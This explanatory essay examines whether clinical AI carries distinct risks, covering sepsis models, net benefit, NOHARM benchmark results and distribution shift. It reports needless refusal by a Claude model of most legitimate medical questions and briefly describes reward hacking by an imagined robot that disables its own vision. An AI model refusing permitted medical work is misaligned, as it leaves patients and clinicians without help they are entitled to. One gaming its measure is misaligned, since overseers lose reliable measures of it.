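# Are the risks of AI in healthcare distinct, and which parts of AI safety carry over to clinical settings?

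## Clinical AI, and what it means for a risk to be distinct

Clinical AI is any AI system whose output can affect a patient's diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. Examples include a score used to alert nurses when a patient's condition is worsening, a program that measures a tumour on a scan, and a chatbot that answers a question about chest pain. Hospitals have used statistical prediction for decades, but there are now more products, and they affect a larger share of a clinician's work.

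Clinical AI systems are sometimes wrong, and a wrong output can injure someone. That may not make medicine a special case, because similar learning methods also fail when they screen job applications and steer cars, and a sizeable research field already studies why. If clinical AI fails for the same reasons, that field's remedies should carry over, and general AI law might be enough to govern it. If medicine adds dangers of its own, hospitals and regulators need more specific remedies and rules. Whether the risks are distinct depends partly on the kind of system and partly on what "distinct" means.

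### Four kinds of clinical AI

Risk predictors use a patient's record to estimate what will happen next. The Epic Deterioration Index, made by the records company Epic Systems, combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and recalculates a hospital patient's score every 15 minutes. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes its use in 11 hospitals, where a score in the highest band alerts a rapid response team. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but this kind of comparison cannot rule out the effect of other improvements over the same period.

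Such tools are common in the United States. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Use was much more common among hospitals that belonged to a larger group (86%) than among independent ones (37%). Only about half of the hospitals approached answered the survey.

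Image readers find or measure something in a scan or photograph. In October 2026, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) listed a newly cleared program that uses a CT scan of the heart to estimate fractional flow reserve, a measure of how far a narrowed artery holds back blood. Cardiologists otherwise measure this by passing a wire into the artery. Clearance comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may go on sale in the US. Radiology dominates the list of AI devices that the agency had authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reported that the total across all specialties had reached about 1,600 by September 2026. This total is a poor guide to use because it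 counts each device once, whether many hospitals run it or none do.

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and generates text in response to input. A typical clinical example is the AI scribe, which drafts a note from the audio of a consultation for the doctor to correct and sign. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI (AI that produces text or images) built into their records, and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Many physicians use AI, but few health systems have deployed generative AI across the whole organisation. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI of some kind, while the trade outlet HIT Consultant cites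 a Deloitte survey in which just 2% of health systems had deployed generative AI organisation-wide. Neither figure includes patients who consult a chatbot at home.

Agents take actions as well as giving advice. A risk predictor would flag a falling potassium level, while an agent could also order the replacement and book the repeat blood test. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports a survey in which 88% of healthcare organisations were preparing for autonomous agents. That figure describes intentions, and Imprivata has an interest in it because it sells software that controls who may log in to hospital systems. The 72% running unapproved AI may be more important, since an organisation can hardly supervise a tool it never approved.

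### AI safety and patient safety

Two fields study what can go wrong. One is AI safety, which is about keeping AI systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. Much of its published work is on more mundane problems than human extinction, which public discussion often links to the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data.

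The field's best-known list of problems comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were interested in accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer had one task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They named five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the system damages something that its task description left out, as when the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
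- Reward hacking: the system scores well on its measure without achieving what the measure stands for. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: checking the system against the real goal costs too much to do often, so it extrapolates, perhaps badly, from a few checks.
- Safe exploration: a system that learns by trial may try something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
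- Distribution shift: the system meets cases unlike its training data. Habits that suit an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Patient safety developed in hospitals as the study of injuries caused by care itself. It distinguishes hazards, which could injure a patient, from harm, the injury itself. A near miss is a hazard that is caught before it causes harm. If a dosing program suggests ten times the right amount of a blood thinner, the suggestion is a hazard. It becomes a near miss if a pharmacist strikes it out, and it causes harm if a nurse gives the dose and the patient bleeds. Near misses often outnumber injuries, as *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out, and hospitals collect reports of them to find weak points before anyone gets hurt.

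The field also tends to examine the whole system of care rather than only the part that failed. Its definition of a safety event includes equipment faults and communication breakdowns as well as individual mistakes. It looks at successes the same way. In the Rutgers Health account, one of the senior researchers credits the fall in deaths to "the partnership around the algorithm", meaning the staff training, the automatic alerts and the teams who responded to them. The same score might not have saved anyone in a hospital without those teams.

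People outside medicine also think this way. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real accidents, including the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to identify the woman, who was crossing outside a crosswalk. But federal investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause, because managers could review how their test drivers behaved and rarely did. Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety work focuses too much on the developer's design and too little on the people around the product, and a patient safety officer would probably agree.

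### Cause, cost and the chance of catching an error

A risk of AI in medicine can differ from its counterpart elsewhere in its cause, in the harm an error does, or in the chance that someone catches the error in time. The cause is the mechanism that produces the wrong output. As a rough check, the cause is shared if the same method would produce the same fault in a bank or a warehouse. Harm covers what the patient loses if no one catches the error, and whether anyone can undo the loss. The chance of catching an error depends on who sees the output, what else they know, and how much time they have.

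The same technical fault can do more harm in a clinic than elsewhere, and be harder to notice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for detecting sight-threatening eye disease that worked well on scans from one machine but not on scans from another. Its developers added a step that converted every machine's scans into a common form. The cause was distribution shift, which would affect a parcel-sorting camera just as badly after a change of lens. But when a parcel goes to the wrong depot, somebody notices and it arrives a day late. If the eye system had reached a clinic without the fix, a patient with treatable disease could have been sent home reassured and might have lost sight permanently. Neither patient nor doctor would have seen any sign of the error that day, and when the eye failed months later, it would have looked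 like the ordinary course of the disease.

The three quantities combine in a simple way. Let *p* be the probability of a wrong output, *c* the chance that someone catches it in time, and *h* the harm when nobody does. The expected harm per case is then

*p* × (1 − *c*) × *h*.

Two systems with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If people catch 90% of the errors in one setting and 50% in another, five times as many go uncaught in the second, even if *h* is the same. The formula is crude because its terms are not independent. Challen and colleagues note that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, so lowering *p* may also lower *c*.

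In hospitals, *c* may often be low. Patients and their families have traditionally been among the first to notice that something has gone wrong, but Joyce and colleagues observe that most clinical AI is invisible to them, so they may complain about an injury without mentioning the tool that contributed to it. Hospitals' own checks are also patchy. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 57% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for bias. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only give recommendations usually have limited potential for harm compared with systems that control something directly. That holds when the person receiving a recommendation can tell whether it is good.

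Separating the cause of an error, the harm it does and the chance of catching it also helps in choosing a response. If the cause is shared with another industry, a technical remedy from that industry may be worth trying. Greater harm is a reason to demand stronger evidence before use. When errors are hard to catch, any rule that relies on a doctor's supervision is weaker, however good the technology.

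### An early sorting of clinical hazards

In 2019, Challen and colleagues made one of the earlier attempts to bring the two fields together. Writing for hospital safety staff, they sorted eleven hazards by when they expected each to matter. At the time, most medical research on machine learning concerned programs that classify images or records.

| Expected | Hazard | What goes wrong | Among the five problems of 2016? |
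|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | Distribution shift | Patients or equipment differ from the training data | Yes |
| Short term | Insensitivity to impact | Training treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal mistakes | No |
| Short term | Black-box decisions | Nobody can inspect the reasons for an output | No |
| Short term | Unsafe failure mode | The system gives an answer when it lacks the data for one | No |
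| Medium term | Automation complacency | A busy clinician stops considering alternatives once the machine agrees | No |
| Medium term | Outmoded practice | The system cannot adapt after the withdrawal of a drug | No |
| Medium term | Self-fulfilling prediction | A poor prognosis leads to less treatment, which makes the prognosis come true | No |
| Long term | Negative side effects | A ventilator program keeps oxygen up today and damages the lungs over time | Yes |
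| Long term | Reward hacking | The system meets its target and misses the goal behind it | Yes |
| Long term | Unsafe exploration | A system that learns on the job tries a dangerous dose | Yes |
| Long term | Unscalable oversight | Supervision takes more time than patients or staff can give | Yes |

Challen and colleagues classed four of the five problems from 2016 as long-term. They associated these problems with systems that act alone and keep learning, and judged such systems to be a long way off in medicine. Hospitals' current plans for agents already cast doubt on that forecast. The article also doesn't mention language models, which reflects when it was written.

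The sorting was stricter than the 2016 paper required. Amodei and colleagues thought that autonomy worsens the problems they described, but that those problems can exist without it. One of the short-term hazards belongs to the same family as reward hacking. A developer who trains a skin cancer program for accuracy, when the real aim is to avoid fatal misses, has chosen the wrong objective, even if the program has no autonomy. The dates in the table are better read as a guess about when products will appear than as a property of the hazards.

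### Three positions on medicine

One view is that medicine is just another sector, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh come closest to holding it. They describe AI safety as a natural extension of older safety practice and mention medicine alongside aviation without setting it apart. Amodei and colleagues offer some support when they argue that side effects are similar across very different tasks, so a solution for one might transfer to others. The view is attractive because a single set of methods would serve every sector. However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is weak evidence about medicine, because it excluded papers whose contributions applied to only one domain and was therefore unlikely to find hazards specific to hospitals.

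The opposite view, that medicine is a special case, appears mainly in what institutions do. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI that HIT Consultant describes as the first of its kind built specifically for US healthcare. Two months later the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Neither step shows that the hazards have medical causes, because a body responsible for hospitals or devices will write rules for them whatever makes the software fail. The case for separate treatment is stronger when it rests on how much harm errors do and how likely people are to catch them, and the observations of Joyce and colleagues about invisible tools support it on those grounds.

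Others hold that the causes of risk are general to AI and the setting is special. Challen and colleagues took their framework from general AI research and added clinical circumstances such as tired clinicians and withdrawn drugs. In *Safety challenges of AI in medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the hazards of medical AI into those specific to language models and those common to all AI, such as poor performance on a new population or a badly specified objective. They have no separate class for technical faults that occur only in medicine. In their account, medicine makes these general problems worse, because hospitals use different terms, units and scanners, so data from one may not fit a model from another. This view seems the most plausible starting point of the three, but it is too coarse to act on until someone has applied it to each hazard.

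It also assumes that a risk's cause can be separated from its setting, and a case in Raji and Dobbe suggests that this may not always be so. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system drew on official guidelines and journal articles instead. An internal investigation found that it fell short, and no physician trusted it enough to use it on actual patients. Developers in any industry can make the mistake of training a system on a substitute for real data, so by the bank-or-warehouse check the cause is shared, even though the reason for the substitute here was medical. A developer who tried the obvious remedy from another industry, collecting more realistic data, would have run into the same privacy law.

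## The cost of errors in medicine and the harm of doing nothing

A clinical AI system that looks for disease can miss a patient who is ill (a false negative) or flag one who is healthy (a false positive). These errors rarely do equal harm. If a program overlooks an ovarian cancer, the surgeon may choose an operation too limited to treat it. If it mistakes a benign growth for cancer, the patient may have a bigger operation than she needed. That is a real injury, but most patients would prefer it to a missed cancer.

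Accuracy, the share of patients a system classifies correctly, gives a missed disease and a false alarm equal weight. Challen and colleagues listed this hazard as insensitivity to impact. Their example was a study that compared a skin cancer program with dermatologists. Both had difficulty telling harmless moles from melanoma, but the dermatologists erred on the side of caution and called too many moles malignant, which made them look less accurate. Challen and colleagues considered this caution critical for safety, and wanted developers to train software on how much harm each error does as well as on the right answers.

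### Why the more accurate model can be the worse one

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of patients who are ill. Many prediction models produce a probability instead of a yes or no, so somebody has to set a decision threshold, the probability at which a patient gets a test or treatment. Lowering the threshold tends to raise sensitivity and reduce specificity.

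The choice of threshold implies a view on how bad each error is. Suppose a surgeon will operate when the probability of cancer is 10%, but no lower. Of ten patients at exactly that probability, about one has cancer and nine do not, and the surgeon is only just willing to operate on all ten. The benefit of the one necessary operation must then equal the combined harm of the nine unnecessary ones. For any threshold *t*, a false positive does *t*/(1 − *t*) times as much harm as a true positive does good. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend a measure that uses this weight, called net benefit:

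net benefit = true positives − false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*)

They divide the result by the number of patients, but this example skips that step because whole numbers are easier to follow. An invented disease affects 100 people in a population of 10,000, a prevalence of 1%. Model A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Model B flags far fewer people, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. The table compares both models with two policies that need no model.

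| | Model A | Model B | Flag nobody | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 90 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms | 990 | 198 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Net benefit at a 1% threshold | 80 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 37.9 | 49.6 | 0 | −421.1 |

B is more accurate than A, and flagging nobody is more accurate than either, although it helps no one. A finds 90 ill patients and raises 990 false alarms. At a 1% threshold, finding one ill patient is worth 99 false alarms, so A's score is 90 − 990/99 = 80, which is higher than B's. At a 5% threshold, finding one is worth only 19 false alarms, and B scores higher. A finds 30 more ill patients than B but raises 792 more false alarms, or 26.4 for each additional patient found. A is therefore the better choice only if one missed case does more harm than 26.4 false alarms, which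 corresponds to a threshold below about 3.6%. Whether it does depends on the disease and on whether a false alarm leads to a blood test or to surgery, so more data on the models would not settle the question.

The same arithmetic applies to real patients. Van Calster and colleagues examined ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data on 894 women. At a 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and missed 20. It also flagged 164 women with benign tumours, and its overall accuracy was 79%. If surgeons had given everyone the larger operation, they would have missed no cancers, but 296 more women would have had surgery they did not need. A 10% threshold implies that missing one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations, so sparing those 296 women is worth as much as finding about 33 cancers. After subtracting the 20 missed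 cancers, the benefit of using ADNEX rather than operating on everyone is equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers.

That result depends on the nine-to-one ratio, which doctors disagree about. Clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for ADNEX that ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, only one and a half. Choosing a model by its accuracy can also be a mistake even when nobody disputes the threshold. When the researchers corrected ADNEX's probabilities to match the cancers observed, its sensitivity improved but its accuracy fell, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have kept the version with the worse probabilities.

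### How often language models give harmful advice

Net benefit suits a model that either flags a patient or does not. A language model's advice may contain a dozen separate actions, some harmful, and leave out others that the patient needs. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a test for such advice in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and published a much revised version in July 2026.

The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the record. Physicians narrowed 16,399 of these exchanges to 149 candidates, which specialists then reviewed. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Because the cases come from real questions, they keep some of the gaps and distractions that exam questions leave out. Each case has ten variants, in which physicians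 changed details that should make no difference to the advice. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases.

To list what a doctor might plausibly do in each case, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions, then reduced the 17,278 replies to 4,249 distinct actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29, including 23 specialists, independently rated each action. Their nine-point scale combines an established method for judging whether benefits outweigh risks with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. A high score means that omitting the action would harm the patient, and a low score means that carrying it out would. The scale covers errors of omission, such as failing to order a critical test, and errors of commission, such as recommending a dangerous drug. Scores from 4 to 6 mark an action as uncertain and assign no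 level of harm. The three ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions.

A language model grades each answer by comparing it with the list for that case and recording which actions the answer recommends and which it omits. An answer with at least one severe error of either kind counts as potentially severe.

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four tools for clinicians that search medical literature before answering. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, list the percentage of cases in which each system made potentially severe errors. The clinicians' tools had the lowest rates, from 2.9% for AMBOSS LiSA to 5.4% for Glass Health. The language models ranged from 8.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 24.6% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Specialised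 training did not guarantee a low rate, since MedGemma 27B, a Google model built for medicine, made such errors in 14.4% of cases, in the middle of the general-purpose models. The study used only 100 underlying cases, so small differences between models mean little.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that did nothing in every case. Its inaction had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than even the worst language model.

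A harmful recommendation can look reasonable. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication to prevent another reaction. A doctor who disagreed with that plan could have objected to it, but an omission is harder to spot because everything the answer mentions may be sound.

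The percentages, which Wu and colleagues describe as scores against a list of actions on selected cases, don't measure how often patients are actually injured. The cases were mildly puzzling outpatient problems, not emergencies or routine visits. The share of omissions may also be somewhat inflated, because the grader scores only recommendations that match an action on the list, and a harmful idea that nobody anticipated would go uncounted. Some omissions probably reflect brevity, since general-purpose models scored better when the researchers prompted them to be complete. Omissions would probably still make up most of the errors, because the lists already contain the bad ideas of eight language models.

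Automated grading also calls for caution. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five language models scored the same medical answers for seven kinds of harm. One model's scores for factual harm averaged 0.4 times the panel's mean, while another's scores for social harm averaged about twice the mean. But those models had to judge the harm themselves, whereas the grader in NOHARM only matches text to actions that physicians have already rated. It agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

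The weights in the benchmark's overall score are harder to defend. A moderate error counts as much as eight mild ones, and a severe error as much as 24. Wu and colleagues chose these numbers because they kept the ranking of models stable, whereas Van Calster and colleagues argue that how heavily to weigh one error against another is a medical judgement. The rates of potentially severe error do not depend on the weights.

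### Doctors with and without AI

The 2026 version added a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, such as internet searches and reference works; for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4; and for two they could use anything they liked. The same grader scored all 606 plans against the same lists.

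Doctors wrote better plans when AI was available, although the gain was modest and some never used it. Doctors with AI still scored below the leading models working alone, and they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Adding all of its recommendations to the doctors' own plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or the model. Because these were written plans by volunteers, the study cannot show that any patient would have fared better. It does suggest that doctors, like models, omit appropriate actions, and that a second adviser can fill some of the gaps.

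A second AI system can do some of the same work. When one model reviewed another's advice, the results were on average 2.6 percentage points better than when a model reviewed its own.

### When refusing is the dangerous choice

AI safety research often treats inaction as the safe default, because a system that does nothing adds no harm of its own. A chatbot declines a request that might be dangerous, and an automatic system stops when it meets something unexpected. Challen and colleagues similarly recommended that hospital software refuse to make a prediction when its confidence is low. But inaction is safe only if the person was safe to begin with, and a patient with an untreated infection is already in danger.

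A refusal causes only a short delay if the patient promptly gets good advice elsewhere, but it amounts to doing nothing if the patient gets no other help. The NOHARM figures give a rough break-even point, assuming that patients who find other help get faultless advice and that the rest face the 37% risk of severe harm. Refusing every question would then be safer than answering with GPT-5.5 only if fewer than about 24% of patients went without help (8.9 ÷ 37). For Llama 4 Maverick the figure is about 66%. The true limits are lower, since other help is not faultless. However, a system that refused only when it was likely to be wrong, which is the case Challen and colleagues had in mind, would do much better than one that refused at random.

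In the 2025 version of their study, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of restraint more directly. Models that recommended very freely or very sparingly did worse on safety than those in between. GPT-5, which recommended sparingly by default, gave safer advice when a prompt led it to recommend more. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe because it already recommended a great deal. Whether an instruction to hold back helps or harms patients may therefore depend on how freely the model already recommends.

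Evidence on how often language models refuse legitimate medical questions is mixed. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking results. It tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on eight sets of questions. On most of the sets, the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of the text questions. On MedQA, which is modeled on the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions but answered 96.6% of the rest correctly. On RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses based on symptoms and other features, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Many of these described inherited metabolic disorders such as phenylketonuria, in which an early change of diet can prevent brain damage. Rewording the request produced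 answers for fewer than a tenth of the refused cases.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish the cause of the refusals, which might be the model's training or a separate filter. Anthropic describes a filter for dangerous biology, such as the design of pathogens, but the refused questions do not resemble that. Anthropic also describes a fallback in which an older Claude model answers instead, but the researchers saw no sign of it in any of 1,945 refusals. They asked each question only once, with no surrounding instructions, so a hospital product built on the same model might behave differently.

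Other tests found far fewer refusals. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6%, Fable 5 refused 0.5%, and none of the other 18 models refused any. Most of Opus 5's refusals were of questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports no refusals in 1,600 medical answers, even where the question was potentially hazardous. Needless refusal seems to be a fault of particular models on particular kinds of question, which an average across models would hide.

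Language models that refuse more often do not seem to be safer, so a hospital cannot take a high refusal rate as a sign of a safe product. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a care robot. On average they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and how often a model refused these had no clear link to how often it violated safety rules. In *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), a test based on Australian standards for mental health care, models that refused more often tended to score lower on the ethics of their answers.

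A refusal is at least easier to notice than a poor answer. A doctor who gets no reply knows to look elsewhere, whereas an answer that leaves out the one urgent test appears complete. But a patient at home may notice the refusal and still have nobody else to ask that night.

Because doing nothing can also harm patients, refusing a question or shutting a system down is not always the safe choice in a clinic. Developers need to test for omissions and needless refusals as well as for harmful advice, and a chatbot that declines a question about chest pain should still tell the patient to call an ambulance. Before a hospital switches off a deterioration score because its readings look wrong, it needs to have someone take over the monitoring. If nurses have come to depend on the score, patients may otherwise get less attention than they did before the hospital installed it.

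### Aviation, driving and ordinary care

Lives are at stake in other industries too, so that alone does not make medicine distinct. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to faulty sensor readings. A single fault in an aircraft can kill more people in a few minutes than most clinical errors could. Driving software can also kill, as the Uber crash showed.

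In other industries, too, some errors do more harm than others. Failing to brake for a child is far worse than braking for a shadow, although sudden braking can also cause a collision. Engineers could calculate the net benefit of a braking system with the formula that Van Calster and colleagues use. In medicine, however, the relative weight given to each error varies more. Few people would dispute that failing to brake for the child is worse, but experienced clinicians disagreed widely about ovarian surgery, and two patients with the same scan may reasonably want different thresholds.

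The industries differ more clearly in the harm caused by doing nothing. A self-driving car can usually pull over when its software is uncertain, and an airline can keep an aircraft on the ground if there are doubts about it and accept a delay. Aviation shares part of medicine's problem because an aircraft in flight can't stop, but trained pilots are in the cockpit to take over if the autopilot disconnects. In medicine, the danger often comes from the illness, which continues whether or not the software is running, and there may be no one ready to take over.

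Wu and colleagues argue that the errors of clinical AI should also be compared with those of ordinary care. In the 2025 version of their study, ten internal medicine physicians worked through a subset of the cases without AI, and some models gave safer advice than they did. The later randomised study also found that doctors did worse without AI. Keeping a useful system out of clinics until it is nearly perfect could therefore injure patients. The same argument applies to self-driving cars, which need only be safer than human drivers to save lives.

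Doctors had found these cases difficult enough to send to a specialist, and specialists' judgements were the standard for scoring everyone. In the clinic, then, the alternative to AI would often have been a generalist with a specialist's reply, which neither study tested. The case for AI is strongest where specialist help is slow or unavailable. A baseline is also harder to establish in medicine than on the roads, where police and insurers record crashes, because nobody may notice when a doctor omits a test.

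Developers in any industry can cause these errors by training a system for accuracy when they should weigh the harm from each kind of error, or by building one that holds back too often. The consequences are more distinctive in medicine, because doing nothing can injure a patient and the right balance between misses and false alarms varies between patients. Clinicians will probably notice an outright refusal but are much less likely to notice what a fluent answer has left out.

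## Patients who differ from the training data, and treatment that changes outcomes

A model's measured rates of missed illness and false alarms apply only to patients like those it was tested on. If a hospital buys a model that worked well elsewhere, or keeps the same one for five years, both rates can change even if nobody has altered the software. The usual reason is distribution shift, which means that the new cases differ from the training data.

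A model can also cause a shift itself. Doctors treat the patients it flags, and the treatment changes their outcomes. The hospital then records how these patients fared with treatment, which may be of little use in estimating how ill they would have become without it.

### Where the differences come from

Hospitals differ in their equipment, as the eye-disease case showed, and in their patients. Challen and colleagues expected a skin cancer program to do worse at screening the general public, because it was trained on photographs of moles that doctors had already found suspicious enough to biopsy. Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, imagine a model that predicts infection after a knee replacement. Its developers train it at a private clinic with fairly young, healthy patients. When a public hospital uses it on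 patients with several other diseases, it may recommend antibiotics for people who don't need them.

Treatment practice changes too. When a drug is withdrawn after a safety alert, a programmer can rewrite a fixed rule the same day, but a model that learns from records has to wait for records of the new practice. Developers also sometimes deliberately make the training data differ from the patients the model will see. Many learning methods work best when ill and healthy patients are about equally common in the training data, so developers add or drop cases to balance the two groups. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the model will diagnose a rare disease too often.

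Some models still work when they are moved to a new setting. Challen and colleagues mention a sepsis detector that was trained on data from intensive care patients and still passed a test in a community hospital. But nobody can tell in advance which models will work elsewhere, and a high score at the original hospital is a poor guide.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

One reason is that models learn shortcuts, which are patterns that give the right answer in the training data for reasons unconnected with the disease. Suppose a developer collects chest X-rays from two hospitals, one where 40% of the patients have pneumonia and one where 2% do. The hospitals' machines produce slightly different images, so a model can score quite well by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from, without detecting anything in the lungs. Testing the model on more X-rays from the same two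 hospitals won't expose the problem, because the cue still works there, but it is useless at a third hospital.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues looked for this kind of failure using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. They trained models on X-rays from different combinations of hospitals and tested them on X-rays from the others, and performance varied.

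More recent evidence comes from pathology, where large general models turn a microscope image of tissue into a list of numbers that other programs use for diagnosis. If two images have similar numbers, the tissue should be similar. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared how strongly each image matched the 50 images with the most similar numbers, by cancer type and by hospital. Cancer type mattered more in only one of the models. Overall, the images clustered by hospital more clearly than by cancer.

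*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives further results from that evaluation, which covered ten models. For nine of them, it was possible to predict an image's hospital with 93–99% accuracy. Wrong diagnoses tended to occur when an image resembled others from the same hospital that showed a different disease, which suggests that information about the hospital affected the diagnoses.

Differences in hospitals' stains, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory routines leave these traces, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), which retrained ten such models to be less sensitive to them. Simpler corrections have had limited success. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes how Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models, standardising the images' colours and adjusting the numbers the models produced to remove differences between hospitals. Performance still dropped from one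 hospital to another. Models with more training data were generally more robust, which suggests that more data helps but hasn't yet solved the problem.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a clinical model at hospitals outside its training data involves sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which also makes the deterioration score described earlier, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted.

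Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pooled the independent studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

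The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Distribution shift explains only part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan article, quotes a researcher who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient had it. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion without giving doctors new information.

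Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. All four sites had adjusted the model beforehand, so the study can't show how well it works without that step.

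The sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed many more patients. The model did better where most sepsis began in the emergency department and worse at large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

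False alarms also remain common. At the 60% setting, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The software recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and false alarms seem more frequent when counted by individual score, as nurses experience them, than by whole stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 by stay but only 0.62 by prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

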